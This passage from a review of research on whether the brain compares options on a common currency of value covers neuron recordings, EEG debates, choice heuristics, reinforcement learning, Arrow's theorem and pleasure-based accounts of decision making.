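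Researchers can separate value from identity by changing what a reward is worth without changing the reward itself. For example, a monkey that has drunk a lot of one juice wants it less, so a signal for the juice's value should fall while a signal for its identity stays constant. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that satiety for one juice changed the OFC's value signals for combinations of juices. Identity alone cannot explain this change, but attention might, because a monkey that is tired of a juice may also pay less attention to it.

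Each test rules out some explanations and leaves others. Hayden and Niv point out that researchers cannot control for some factors, such as attention that shifts without eye movement. Controlling for the rest can make a task so contrived that it reveals little about ordinary choices.

### How a few juices can look like a scale

Hayden and Niv's main worry about neuron recordings is that most experiments use very few options. Suppose a neuron responds with a different strength to each of three juices, in an order unrelated to value. Of the six possible orders, one matches the monkey's ranking and another reverses it, so a third of such neurons would appear to follow value, half responding more strongly as value rises and half more weakly. With four juices the share drops to 1 in 12, and with six it is 1 in 360.

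This would explain why some OFC neurons fire more for better options, others fire less, and many respond most to options in between. In one experiment that Hayden and Niv discuss, a program could decode from OFC activity which of four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml, a picture signalled. Two pictures stood for each amount, and the program might have learned to recognise the pictures or the outcomes even if the OFC did not place them on a scale. This concern applies less to the chosen value cells that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found, because their experiments varied the amounts of both juices over many offers.

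Another problem is that neurons' responses to an option often depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons in monkeys responded strongly to an option when the alternative was worse and weakly when it was better. Defenders of value signals can say that the neurons rescale their responses to the available options. Hayden and Niv think a simpler explanation is that the neurons represent a preference between the two options. If so, the neurons could not be supplying the values that the brain compares, because a preference is the result of a comparison.

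Presenting the options one after the other should help, because the animal can value the first before it has anything to compare it with. In such experiments, neural activity followed the value of the first option, but it also reflected how likely the monkey was to choose it. When the second option appeared, activity followed the difference between their values. This finding counts against a common currency as Hayden and Niv define it, but not as Sripada does.

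### Two small rewards against one larger one

Hayden and Niv propose a more demanding test. Researchers would show a monkey two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together, a combination it had never seen, and compare the neurons' response with their response to a single offer of 0.10 ml. The two responses should be similar if the neurons represent value, but there is no reason to expect this if they represent identity. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment of this kind.

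Both options come to 0.10 ml, so the test does not assume that twice as much juice is worth twice as much. But neurons that only track the volume of juice would pass it too. Combining two different juices removes that problem, and Wolfram Schultz's laboratory had already published such an experiment in 2019. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, Schultz's summary of this research, single neurons responded similarly to combinations that the monkey liked equally, even though the amounts of each juice differed. They responded more strongly to a preferred combination even when it contained less of one juice.

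These results meet part of Hayden and Niv's demand, since neither the volume of one juice nor a simple code for identity would produce them. But Hayden and Niv want new combinations, and these become familiar over the many choices researchers need to find out which ones an animal likes equally. The results also show that two mixtures produce the same response, not that a new sum produces the same response as one larger reward.

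Cross and colleagues came close to making the second comparison in people when they used brain activity for single items to predict the value of pairs, but their results suggested a code that rescales rather than one with fixed units.

Hayden and Niv also suggest changing people's preferences without changing what the goods are worth. Simply seeing something more often can make people like it more, and they argue that a true value signal should not follow such a change. OFC activity does change when researchers shift preferences in ways that should leave economic value unchanged. Defenders can easily reply that the good's subjective value changed along with the preference. Hayden and Niv admit that the problem is fundamental, because researchers have no measure of value independent of behaviour. The test with combined rewards is therefore the more useful of the two.

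### Reacting to the options and choosing between them

Even a signal that represents value may be unrelated to the choice. Someone who sees two attractive goods may feel pleased before starting to compare them. In *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024) used EEG to separate this reaction, which they call appraisal, from signals related to the choice.

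The researchers recorded from 39 people who chose between pairs of consumer goods and could win one of the goods they picked. Participants had up to four seconds for each choice. They rated every good beforehand, and afterwards rated how much they had liked each pair and how confident they had been. The researchers combined these ratings into one measure of how attractive each pair was overall and another of how hard it was to choose.

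The two measures were associated with different brain signals. Activity towards the back of the scalp increased with the attractiveness of the pair and peaked about 0.7 seconds after the goods appeared. This signal was stimulus-locked, meaning that it occurred at a consistent time after the goods appeared. Activity related to difficulty, at both the front and the back of the scalp, was response-locked, meaning that its timing was more consistent relative to the moment of choice.

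The difficulty signal did not behave like accumulating evidence, though it had seemed a plausible candidate. Suppose a choice happens when the evidence reaches 10, and the evidence climbs by 20 per second in easy choices and by 10 per second in hard ones. At 0.3 seconds before the response, the evidence is at 4 in an easy choice and 7 in a hard one. A signal that tracks the evidence should therefore be higher before hard choices and peak around the response. Frömer and colleagues found that the difficulty signal was higher before easy choices and peaked more than half a second too early.

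### How averaging can produce a ramp

Earlier studies had found that the centroparietal positivity (CPP), a positive voltage over the middle and back of the scalp, seemed to behave like accumulating evidence. Frömer and colleagues suspected that some of these findings came from aligning the recordings to the moment of response and then averaging them.

Suppose the brain produces a brief response 0.5 seconds after the options appear, whatever the person goes on to do. This brain response comes 0.2 seconds before the person responds if the choice takes 0.7 seconds, and 1 second before if it takes 1.5 seconds. Suppose also that the person makes ten quick choices, and that the brain response has a height of 10 in each.

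| Time taken to choose | Number of choices | When the brief response falls | Average over all ten choices at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 1 | 0.4 s before choosing | 1 |
| 0.8 s | 2 | 0.3 s before choosing | 2 |
| 0.7 s | 3 | 0.2 s before choosing | 3 |
| 0.6 s | 4 | 0.1 s before choosing | 4 |

The average climbs steadily from 1 to 4 as the choice approaches, although activity does not climb in any single recording. Slower choices also contribute the activity furthest from the response, as they would if their evidence had built up more gradually.

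The illusion is easier to spot when choices take longer. In the main experiment, half of the choices took more than about 1.7 seconds, and the single recordings showed a response about 0.35 seconds after the goods appeared. The slower the choice, the more time separated this response from the moment of choosing. When the researchers kept only choices faster than 1.25 seconds, the averages began to resemble the ramp from earlier studies. A second experiment, also with 39 people, gave the same results.

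### Modelling both signals together

Frömer and colleagues then reanalysed four earlier datasets in which people had less time. In one, 21 people chose between snacks. In the other three, people made perceptual judgments, such as which of two patterns had more contrast. A standard analysis found the typical ramp in all four. The researchers then estimated the two kinds of signal jointly:

activity = S(time since the options appeared) + R(time until the response) + noise.

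The analysis estimates the curves S and R from all the recordings at once. It can separate them because response times vary. For example, the moment 0.2 seconds before a response comes 0.5 seconds after the options appear in a 0.7-second choice, but 1.3 seconds after in a 1.5-second choice. Activity at that moment might be 6 in the quick choice and 1 in the slow one. If S has faded to zero by 1.3 seconds, then R is 1 at that moment and S is 5 at 0.5 seconds. With this correction, the response-locked signs of accumulation were no longer statistically significant in any of the four datasets.

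In *Regressing away common neural choice signals does not make them artifacts* (2025), O'Connell, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues object that this analysis would also remove a real ramp. Evidence starts to build up soon after the options appear and stops at the response, so the ramp stretches when a choice is slow, which neither S nor R can do.

Suppose a real ramp rises evenly from 0 to 10 during each choice. At 0.2 seconds before the response, it has reached about 7.1 in a 0.7-second choice and 8.7 in a 1.5-second choice. The joint model can account for this difference by making S higher at 1.3 seconds into the choice than at 0.5 seconds. Subtracting S then removes the real difference between fast and slow choices.

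O'Connell and colleagues ran the analysis on simulated ramps and found that the differences shrank much as they had in the reanalysed data. In the contrast experiment, one version of the analysis had, oddly, moved the difference between fast and slow decisions into the period before the evidence appeared. The same shift occurred with a simulated ramp. Frömer and colleagues had argued from their own simulations that an accumulation signal would still show up in S, in R or in both. O'Connell and colleagues reply that splitting the signal between the two can leave each part too weak to detect.

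The objection is strong for perceptual decisions, because other evidence that the CPP reflects accumulation does not depend on averages aligned to the response. For instance, brief changes to an image during a decision alter how the CPP builds up and predict what people do next. Frömer and colleagues accept that overlap alone cannot easily explain this. A fairer analysis would include a component that can stretch with response time.

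The two groups agree about choices between goods. O'Connell and colleagues see compelling evidence that the CPP does not trace the comparison of values, because the single recordings show its peak drifting away from the response even without joint modelling. They suggest the CPP may reflect people recognising the goods, which they must do before comparing them. The reanalysis of the snack choices is weaker evidence because it relies on the disputed method.

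### What the dispute means for a common currency

This matters less for the idea of a common currency than for the idea of evidence accumulation. The brain could put a snack and a phone charger on one scale and compare them in a region whose activity barely reaches the scalp, or compare them without any gradual build-up. Even a genuine build-up would not show that the brain computes a total for each option.

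The findings do weaken the inference that a signal that follows value helps to make the choice. Knowing the combined attractiveness of two goods does not help anyone choose between them. A brain scan is too slow to separate appraisal from comparison, so vmPFC activity during a purchase could reflect either or both. The choose-best and choose-worst experiment had already suggested a mixture of the two. HajiHosseini and Hutcherson found a taste signal that did not detectably change when people regulated their choices, and this signal could also be an appraisal.

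An appraisal signal might still use a common scale, and Frömer and colleagues did not test whether theirs does. The overlap between signals also has no bearing on experiments in which electrically stimulating monkey OFC changed the animals' choices. Those experiments remain the most direct evidence that value signals can influence choice.

### Wrong models of the choice process

Researchers often use a model of choice to interpret brain signals, and a mistaken model can produce a spurious finding. Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026), in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, re-examined an experiment in which 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of abstract images. Each image was worth €0.10 to €0.80, and participants received the value of one image picked at random from the pair they chose.

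The original researchers concluded that people lower their decision threshold when the pairs have similar values, to answer before the deadline. They then used this account to predict activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. But someone who knows exactly how much the two values differ already knows which pair is better, so they would have little reason to adjust the threshold.

A threshold that falls with time in every choice can give the same impression. If it starts at 2 and falls by 1 per second, it will be at 1.6 when an easy choice ends after 0.4 seconds and at 1.4 when a hard one ends after 0.6 seconds. An analysis that assumes a constant threshold within each choice will produce a lower estimate for hard choices, even though the person applied the same rule to both.

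Ritz and colleagues found that falling thresholds, along with task features confounded with difficulty, could explain the apparent adjustment for difficulty. A model in which evidence for each option leaks away over time and the options inhibit each other could also explain it. This model included no adjustment for difficulty, yet it fitted the group's choices and response times better than drift diffusion models that did.

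These results show that a model's good fit to people's choices is weak evidence for its mechanism. The same caution applies to estimates of when taste and health enter a decision, which also depend on assumptions about the threshold. The results do not count against a common currency, because the competing models also start from the values of the options.

### Values that change between choices

In many experiments, researchers measure each good's value once, at the start, and treat any later inconsistency as noise. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on data from 30 people. Participants first stated how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks, then made 210 choices between pairs. They picked the snack with the higher stated value only 64% of the time.

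Some of this inconsistency depended on timing, as people were more likely to repeat their choice when the same pair reappeared sooner. Inaccurate initial ratings alone could not produce this, because an error in a fixed value would affect choices equally throughout the session.

Zylberberg and colleagues therefore let the values change after each choice. Their algorithm raised the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount and lowered that of the rejected snack by the same amount. The best-fitting amount was 18 cents on average. Suppose someone values crisps at $1.50 and chocolate at $1.40 but picks the chocolate. The new values are $1.32 for crisps and $1.58 for chocolate, so the algorithm now predicts that the person will choose chocolate over crisps next time.

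The changing values predicted choices and accounted for vmPFC activity better than the stated values did. Experiments that rely on a single set of ratings may therefore underestimate how closely the vmPFC follows value. But a value that changes by 18 cents with each choice is unlikely to be a stored price that the brain looks up. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people construct values while they deliberate, and that whatever is on their mind, such as a craving for salt, carries over to later choices.

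Hayden and Niv warn that if value can shift with every recent event, it may explain nothing beyond what those events already explain. The changing values avoid part of this objection because they also predicted response times, which the researchers had not used to estimate them. But they don't show that the brain updates a single number for each snack. Someone who starts to crave salt may be giving more weight to saltiness. If so, choosing pretzels should make them more likely to choose other salty snacks too. If only the value of the pretzels has risen, the values of other snacks should stay the same.

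## Can people choose without computing overall values?

Hayden and Niv argue that people can compute overall values when they have to, but seldom need to. In their example, someone choosing between an orange and a car can take the orange if they're thirsty or the car if they have to get somewhere, without working out an overall value for either. Critics of the single-scale view have described several ways to choose without overall values, and Sripada has replied to each.

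### Stopping at the first good reason

Heuristics are shortcuts that ignore some of the available information. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed one for choices between gambles. When each gamble has two possible outcomes and neither can lose money, it has three steps:

1. Compare the smallest amounts the gambles can pay. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
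2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the minimum. If these differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

Suppose the choice is between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. A tenth of the top prize is 400, rounded to 500 because people tend to think in round numbers. The minimums, 3,000 and 0, differ by far more than 500, so someone using the heuristic takes the certain 3,000, as 80% of people did. Now suppose the choice is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Both minimums are 0, and the chances of winning nothing (75% and 80%) are only 5 points apart, so the choice depends on the top prize. Someone using the heuristic takes the gamble for 4,000, as 65% of people did. The second pair is the first with the chances of winning divided by four, so someone who weights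 the utility of each prize by its probability should prefer the same prize in both pairs.

The heuristic never combines a prize with a probability, and it can produce inconsistent preferences. Someone using it would choose a 30% chance of $50 over a 36% chance of $45, and the 36% chance of $45 over a 42% chance of $40. But they would choose the 42% chance of $40 over the 30% chance of $50, because those probabilities differ by more than 10 points. People made similarly circular choices among five gambles in an earlier experiment, and the heuristic matches the majority choice in nine of the ten pairings.

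Elimination by aspects, which Tversky proposed in 1972, can handle many options. The chooser starts with the most important feature, discards every option that lacks it, and moves on to the next feature until one option remains. Someone looking for a flat might first discard those above $1,500 a month, then those without a second bedroom, then those far from a station. They would eliminate a $1,510 flat in the first round, however good its other features were.

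Brandstätter and colleagues apply the priority heuristic only to difficult choices, which excludes pairs of gambles with very different expected values. People must therefore have some way to notice such a difference before they use the heuristic. *How to study cognitive decision algorithms* concludes that strict tests of several heuristics have led to a more critical view of how valid and widely applicable they are. According to *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, simple heuristics that make trade-offs predict people's choices well when the problems are easy. The paper also cites research in which people who thought aloud while choosing rarely calculated expected values, even when they picked the gamble with the higher one. They made remarks such as that $900 is a lot more than $125.

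Hayden and Niv add that a system without overall values can still produce signals that resemble them. For example, a honeybee swarm looking for a new home sends out scouts. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but each scout assesses only three or four of them, and does so poorly. It then signals how good its site is, and support builds for some sites more than others as scouts compete for followers. Support for a site correlates with its overall quality, though no bee has calculated that quality. However, the scouts' signals do put sites with different merits on one scale, so the swarm may have a common currency in Sripada's sense.

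### Using value to pick a heuristic

Sripada accepts that someone using a heuristic does not choose directly by the value of the options, but replies that value may govern which heuristic they use. He calls value in this role a meta-level currency, which compares strategies or decision systems. An options-level currency compares the goods themselves.

People look at only a few attributes when those are enough for a good choice, and come closer to weighing all of them when many matter. Lieder and Griffiths explain this with a model in which people learn how well each strategy works for each type of problem and subtract the value of the time it takes. Suppose weighing everything earns $10 on average and takes eight minutes, while a shortcut earns $9 and takes one. If a minute is worth 50 cents, the shortcut nets $8.50 and weighing everything nets $6. Sripada reports that the model had more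 support than three simpler accounts of how people pick strategies.

A meta-level currency could also settle conflicts between decision systems. Suppose one system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another stores only recommendations and favours B. The brain can't compare a 12 with a recommendation, but it could still estimate which system is better to follow. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found that people relied more on a planning system when accuracy paid more, but only if planning improved accuracy. If people simply tried harder for more money, they would have planned more in both cases.

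This is good evidence that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits, but weaker evidence about how they compare unlike goods. To learn that a shortcut works well for choosing flats, someone has to judge how well the chosen flats turned out, which again requires weighing price against size and location. Experiments that pay for accuracy avoid this problem because the payment already puts every outcome on one scale.

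### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv propose instead that the brain learns policies directly. Their main example is the actor-critic learner, a reinforcement learning algorithm with two parts. The critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation, averaged over the actions the learner currently takes. The actor holds a weight for each action, and the learner is more likely to take actions with larger weights. After each action, the learner subtracts the critic's expectation from the reward to get a reward prediction error. A positive error increases that action's weight, and a negative error reduces it. The critic also moves its expectation towards the reward.

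Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If the learner starts by choosing at random, the critic's estimate of the reward settles at 2.25 drops. The errors (reward minus estimate) are then −1.25, −0.25, +0.75 and +0.75, so the learner becomes more likely to choose the last two actions. This raises the critic's estimate towards 3, and the error for the 2-drop action falls to almost −1.

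The third and fourth actions are equally good, but the learner may try the third more often early on. Each success makes the learner more likely to repeat that action. Hayden and Niv point out that the weights can end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights don't show that the fourth action is as rewarding as the third, or that the second is twice as rewarding as the first. The critic doesn't store this information either, because it holds only one number for the whole situation.

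If the third action became unavailable, a learner that had stored a value for each action would switch to the fourth at once. The actor-critic learner would have to relearn which of the remaining actions was best.

### Do people learn policies or values?

Li and Daw (2011), in *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update*, looked for signs of policy learning in people who chose between two options and then saw what both would have paid. If both paid out, someone who tracks each option's value should raise both values, while someone who learns only which option to prefer has no reason to change that preference. Activity in the striatum changed in opposite directions with the reward people received and the reward they missed. A prediction error for a separate value should depend on how much reward people expected, but this activity did not. People's choices were also consistent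 with learning relative preferences.

A later paper, *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, did find an effect of expectation. Striatal activity rose with the difference between the two outcomes and fell with the relative value that people expected from their choice. This suggests that people learn a value for each option, but that this value depends on the alternative.

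Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*. They had 28 people learn about symbols that always appeared in the same pairs. In reward pairs, one symbol won €0.50 on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. In punishment pairs, one symbol lost €0.50 on 25% of trials and the other on 75%. For some pairs, people saw the outcomes of both symbols after each choice.

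Afterwards, people chose between symbols in every possible combination. Among symbols from pairs for which they had seen both outcomes, they picked the better punishment symbol more often than the worse reward symbol, even though the punishment symbol loses 12.5 cents on average and the reward symbol wins 12.5 cents.

Hayden and Niv see this as evidence for policy learning, because people had learned to pick the punishment symbol and to avoid the reward symbol. Palminteri and colleagues disagree. During learning, people had picked the better symbol about equally often in reward and punishment pairs, so if they had learned only a policy, they should later have liked the better symbols from both pairs equally. Instead, they picked the better reward symbol more often.

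The researchers propose that people compare each outcome with the average for its pair:

| Symbol | Average outcome | Average for the pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reward symbol | +37.5 cents | +25 cents | +12.5 cents |
| Worse reward symbol | +12.5 cents | +25 cents | −12.5 cents |
| Better punishment symbol | −12.5 cents | −25 cents | +12.5 cents |
| Worse punishment symbol | −37.5 cents | −25 cents | −12.5 cents |

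Measuring each symbol's value relative to its pair's average explains why people preferred the better punishment symbol to the worse reward symbol. In the fitted model, the worse reward symbol ended up at −4.8 cents and the better punishment symbol at +4.9. People learn a pair's average only gradually, so the adjustment is incomplete and the better reward symbol stays ahead of the better punishment symbol. Relative values also fitted activity in the vmPFC and striatum better than absolute values did.

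People may learn both policies and values. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, a study of 39 people, found both signals that fit an actor-critic learner and signals for updating the values of individual actions. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* found that direct policy learning explained behaviour in a conditioning experiment better than value learning did.

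### What Sripada's reply saves

Sripada replies that the brain can use a common currency in two phases. In the decision phase, it compares the values of options as it chooses. In the learning phase, it uses a single scale of reward to work out which actions to favour. An actor-critic learner uses a common currency only in the learning phase.

Hayden and Niv accept that these algorithms need such a scale to learn, so the reply changes the original claim more than it defends it. Neuroeconomists had proposed that people choose by comparing what the options are worth. If the brain uses the scale only during learning, that may happen long before the choice, and when the person chooses, the brain may no longer hold any information about how much better one option is than another.

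Sripada also argues that a learned policy conveys information about value, because it shows which actions earn the most. But a policy with the weights 0, 0, 1 and 0 shows only which action is best, and his own definition of a common currency requires information about how much better it is.

The results fit Sripada's view better than Hayden and Niv's. The values in Palminteri and colleagues' model are relative, but they are all in cents, and people seem to have used them when they later compared symbols from different pairs.

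### Values that compare only for a purpose

Walasek and Brown make a more basic objection. They argue that people can compare options only with respect to a covering value, a standard that applies in a particular context, such as how well a candidate would teach. Even things as different as chalk and cheese can be compared by how well they would work as paperweights.

Attributes that serve the same covering value can be traded off against each other. Suppose one extra standard deviation of extraversion makes someone 0.7 standard deviations better at teaching, and one of conscientiousness makes them 0.4 better. Two standard deviations of conscientiousness (0.8) then outweigh one of extraversion (0.7). Research would need different weights. Walasek and Brown see no exchange rate between teaching and research, so selectors who care about both must either decide by one of them or count how many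 covering values favour each candidate.

Walasek and Brown use incommensurability to explain why heuristics are so common, since many heuristics avoid trade-offs. But a heuristic that takes attributes in order of importance needs something to set that order. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that no higher value can do this if the covering values are incommensurable, so the order must come from somewhere else. Sripada's meta-level currency is one candidate, though Walasek and Brown would presumably reject it.

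Philosophers have a separate argument that some options do not fit on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone who could be equally successful as a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slight improvement to the legal career should make it the better one, but it doesn't seem to. So the careers appear not to be equal, even though neither is better than the other.

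This may be true of the careers, but it doesn't show how brains compare them. A brain with a single but noisy scale could produce the same hesitation. If someone's estimate of each career varies by the equivalent of thousands of dollars from one day to the next, an extra $100 will hardly ever determine which one they choose.

### Three flats and Arrow's theorem

Without a shared unit for attributes, a chooser can use only the order of the options on each one. Walasek and Brown show that this leads to trouble. Suppose someone ranks three flats as follows:

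| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Size | B | C | A |
| Location | C | A | B |

Suppose a person compares three flats on price, size and location. Flat A is better than B on price and location, B is better than C on price and size, and C is better than A on size and location. If the person prefers whichever flat in a pair is better on most attributes, they will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no flat is the best.

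Majority voting among people can produce the same cycle. In the middle of the 20th century, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem does not depend on majority rule. Treating attributes as voters, suppose we want a rule that turns any set of rankings of three or more options into one consistent overall ranking. We also want three other things:

- An option that is better on every attribute should rank higher.
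- The order of two options should not depend on any third option.
- No single attribute should always decide.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these conditions. Someone who always goes by price has consistent preferences, but price alone then decides every choice, which makes it what Arrow called a dictator. If people instead add up each option's ranks across the attributes, their preference between two options can depend on which others are available. In an example from Walasek and Brown with seven attributes, three apartments have rank totals of 13, 14 and 15, where lower is better. If the second apartment is withdrawn, the first now totals 11 and the third 10, so the apartment that came last now wins.

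The theorem applies because the rule uses only ranks. If the brain also represents how much cheaper A is and how much larger B is, in a common unit, it can add up the advantages and order the options consistently. Walasek and Brown acknowledge this possibility. The theorem therefore shows what follows if attributes have no common unit, but it doesn't show that they lack one. People's inconsistent choices only weakly support the premise that there is no common unit, because a brain that has one can also be inconsistent.

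### How a third option can change a choice

One well-known inconsistency is the attraction effect. Suppose someone is torn between flat A, which is cheap and small, and flat B, which is expensive and large. An agent offers flat D, which is slightly more expensive and slightly smaller than A. Few people want D, because A is better in both respects, but adding D makes people more likely to choose A over B. If the brain looked up a fixed value for each flat, D would make no difference to how A compares with B.

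Multialternative decision field theory, an evidence accumulation model, explains this with comparisons of single attributes. Attention switches at random between cheapness and size. At each moment, the model compares every flat with the average of the others on the attribute in focus and adds the difference to that flat's running total. The table gives an example in which both attributes get equal attention:

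| | Cheapness score | Size score | Lead on cheapness | Lead on size | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 8 | 4 | +2.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Flat B | 4 | 8 | −3.5 | +4.5 | +0.5 |
| Flat D | 7 | 3 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

So far A and B are tied at 0.5. But the model also makes similar options inhibit each other, by subtracting a fraction of each one's total from the other's. D is similar to A and has a negative total, so subtracting a fraction of it raises A's total, from 0.5 to 0.7 if the fraction is 0.2. B is too different from D to benefit much, so it stays near 0.5.

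A new flat about as good as A has the opposite effect. Sripada explains that when people attend to cheapness, their choices are split between A and its near-copy, but when they attend to size, they still choose B. If people had been evenly split between A and B, about half would still choose B, but only a quarter would choose A.

Preferences can also reverse when the question changes. People often choose a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but put a higher price on the unlikely one. An attribute-wise model can explain this if being asked for a price draws attention to the size of the prize. Suppose the likely bet scores 8 for its chance of winning and 2 for its prize, and the unlikely bet scores 2 and 7. If 60% of attention goes to the chance of winning, the likely bet leads by 5.6 to 4.0. If only 30% does, the unlikely bet leads by 5.5 to 3.8.

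Walasek and Brown argue that such shifts are hard to explain with a common currency, because it would fix the exchange rate between attributes. Sripada replies that this is a problem only for the economists' "as if" model. Multialternative decision field theory combines each flat's advantages over the others in price and size into one total, so it uses scalar values, yet it still produces the attraction effect.

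Context effects therefore do not refute the idea that the brain uses scalar values, but they count against a common currency as Hayden and Niv define it, because in this model A's value depends on which other flats are available. Hayden and Niv accept that value-based models can explain these effects if the values adjust to the range on offer.

Walasek and Brown suggest that context effects instead reflect uncertainty about which covering value applies. They expect the effects to disappear if an experimenter tells people choosing a phone to care most about battery life. But this experiment would not distinguish the two views, because a brain that gave nearly all its weight to battery life would also show little effect of context, even if it used a single scale.

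### Can the refined view still be falsified?

Sripada says that the common currency view can be proven false. If people in some domain turn out to choose by fixed rules or by ranks alone, the view is false in that domain. He also names specific models that the view relies on and accepts that it would fail if most of those models failed.

The refined view allows a common currency to compare options or strategies, during choice or learning. If any of these is enough, almost any agent that learns from several kinds of reward will count as using a common currency. The view is testable only if its defenders specify in advance what the currency compares and when.

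A model's good fit to people's choices is not enough to show whether they compute overall values. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* describes a heuristic that finds the attribute on which two options differ most and picks the option that is better on that attribute. In many two-option choices, its predictions resemble those of models that compute utility. The heuristic still has to compare differences on separate attributes, such as price and size, but it doesn't need to measure what either option is worth.

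Better tests use choices for which the two kinds of model make different predictions. In the choice between a certain 3,000 and a chance of 4,000, the priority heuristic picks the certain amount whether the chance is 80% or 95%, because it compares the minimum outcomes, 3,000 and 0, and stops there. Someone who weighs prizes against probabilities should become more willing to gamble as the chance rises. Similarly, removing a learner's favourite action can show whether it knows what the other actions are worth. The finding that people plan more only when planning improves accuracy came from a fair test of a meta-level currency, because the result could have contradicted the idea.

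The claim most at risk from these tests is that people compare the overall values of options as they choose. Neuroeconomists originally made this claim, and Sripada has already given it up for choices that people make with a heuristic.

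## What part do feelings play in computing value?

Feelings could enter into choice in at least three ways. One old suggestion is that the brain compares food, money and safety on a single scale of pleasure, so that people choose whatever they expect to bring the most pleasure after subtracting displeasure. Feelings could instead be one input to value, alongside facts such as prices and probabilities. Or feelings could be the only kind of value that moves people to act, even if the brain never combines them into one number.

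### Adding pleasure and displeasure

Cabanac (1992) argues in *Pleasure the common currency* that pleasure is the shared scale. Pleasure reflects what the body currently needs. Warmth on the skin, for example, feels pleasant to someone who is too cold and unpleasant to someone who is too hot, and food tastes less pleasant as hunger fades. Cabanac proposes that pleasure also settles conflicts between needs, because people add up the pleasures and displeasures of each course of action and choose the one with the highest total.

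In one of his experiments, 12 people spent three sessions in a climate chamber. In one, they played a video game for an hour and rated how pleasant it was every five minutes. In another, they rated how the air felt while the temperature fell from 25°C to 7°C. In the third, they played the game as the chamber cooled and could leave whenever they wanted. If people add pleasure and displeasure, they should leave when the two ratings cancel out.

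Suppose someone rates the game at +20 throughout, and the cold at −10 after 20 minutes and −20 after 30. The prediction is that this person will leave after 30 minutes. Across the group, the fitted line was

actual stay = 0.99 × predicted stay + 5.3 minutes,

so this person would really leave after about 35 minutes. The correlation between predicted and actual stays was 0.98. Cabanac attributes the extra minutes to the time it takes for the cold to become clearly worse than the game is good.

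This is better evidence for a shared unit than most pleasantness ratings, because people rated the game and the cold in separate sessions, yet the ratings cancelled out at about the point when people chose to leave. But the experiment was small, and it does not show that pleasure caused the decision. If the brain computed the value of staying some other way and feelings only reflected the result, the ratings would predict the choice just as well.

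Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007), in *Decision making*, extended the idea to political and social problems. People mostly picked the responses they had rated as pleasant. When told to pick the most rational responses, they still chose pleasant ones, but less pleasant than those they chose spontaneously. Someone who only maximises pleasure should ignore such an instruction, unless following it is itself pleasant. Cabanac similarly describes dieting and dull courses of study as displeasure that people accept for the sake of a greater pleasure. This explanation is convincing only if researchers measure the greater pleasure separately, as they did with the video game, because otherwise it could explain any choice.

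### Turning several needs into one number

Cabanac's theory does not say how pleasant food or warmth should be for a body in a given state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formula for reward that could fill this gap. As in Juechems and Summerfield's later theory of goals, reward is progress towards a list of set points, here for bodily quantities such as glucose and temperature. Keramati and Gutkin call the overall distance from the set points drive:

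drive = (Σ |set pointᵢ − current levelᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after

When n and m are both 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. An animal with a hunger deficit of 3 and a thirst deficit of 4 has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5.

| Need removed | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 4 | 1 |
| Thirst | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 5 |

The formula turns this vector of deficits into a single number without giving food a fixed value. The meal worth 1 to this animal would be worth 3 if the animal weren't thirsty. This fits evidence that a strong need makes rewards that serve other needs less attractive, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

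A drive based on squared distances does not always make food worth more to a hungrier animal. If hunger is the animal's only need, the drive equals the deficit, and one unit of food is worth 1 however hungry the animal is. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make the exponent, n, larger than the root, m. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from hunger alone is the deficit squared, so one unit of food is worth 5 at a deficit of 3 (9 − 4) but only 1 at a deficit of 1.

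When reward equals the drop in drive, gains and losses cancel over time, so the total depends only on where drive starts and ends. An animal whose drive goes from 5 to 1 earns a total of 4, even if its drive climbs to 50 on the way (−45, then +49). Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward keeps the body close to its set points only if the animal gives less weight to later rewards, which gives it a reason to reduce its deficits soon.

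An animal can't wait for digestion to find out what a meal was worth, so in Keramati and Gutkin's model it estimates the benefit from taste and smell. In an older experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths but not one that delivered it straight to their stomachs, although water satisfied their thirst equally well by either route. The model explains the appeal of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, in the same way: the animal mistakenly estimates that it is nourishing. But to explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus that does not depend on need, so reward is no longer only the reduction of a deficit.

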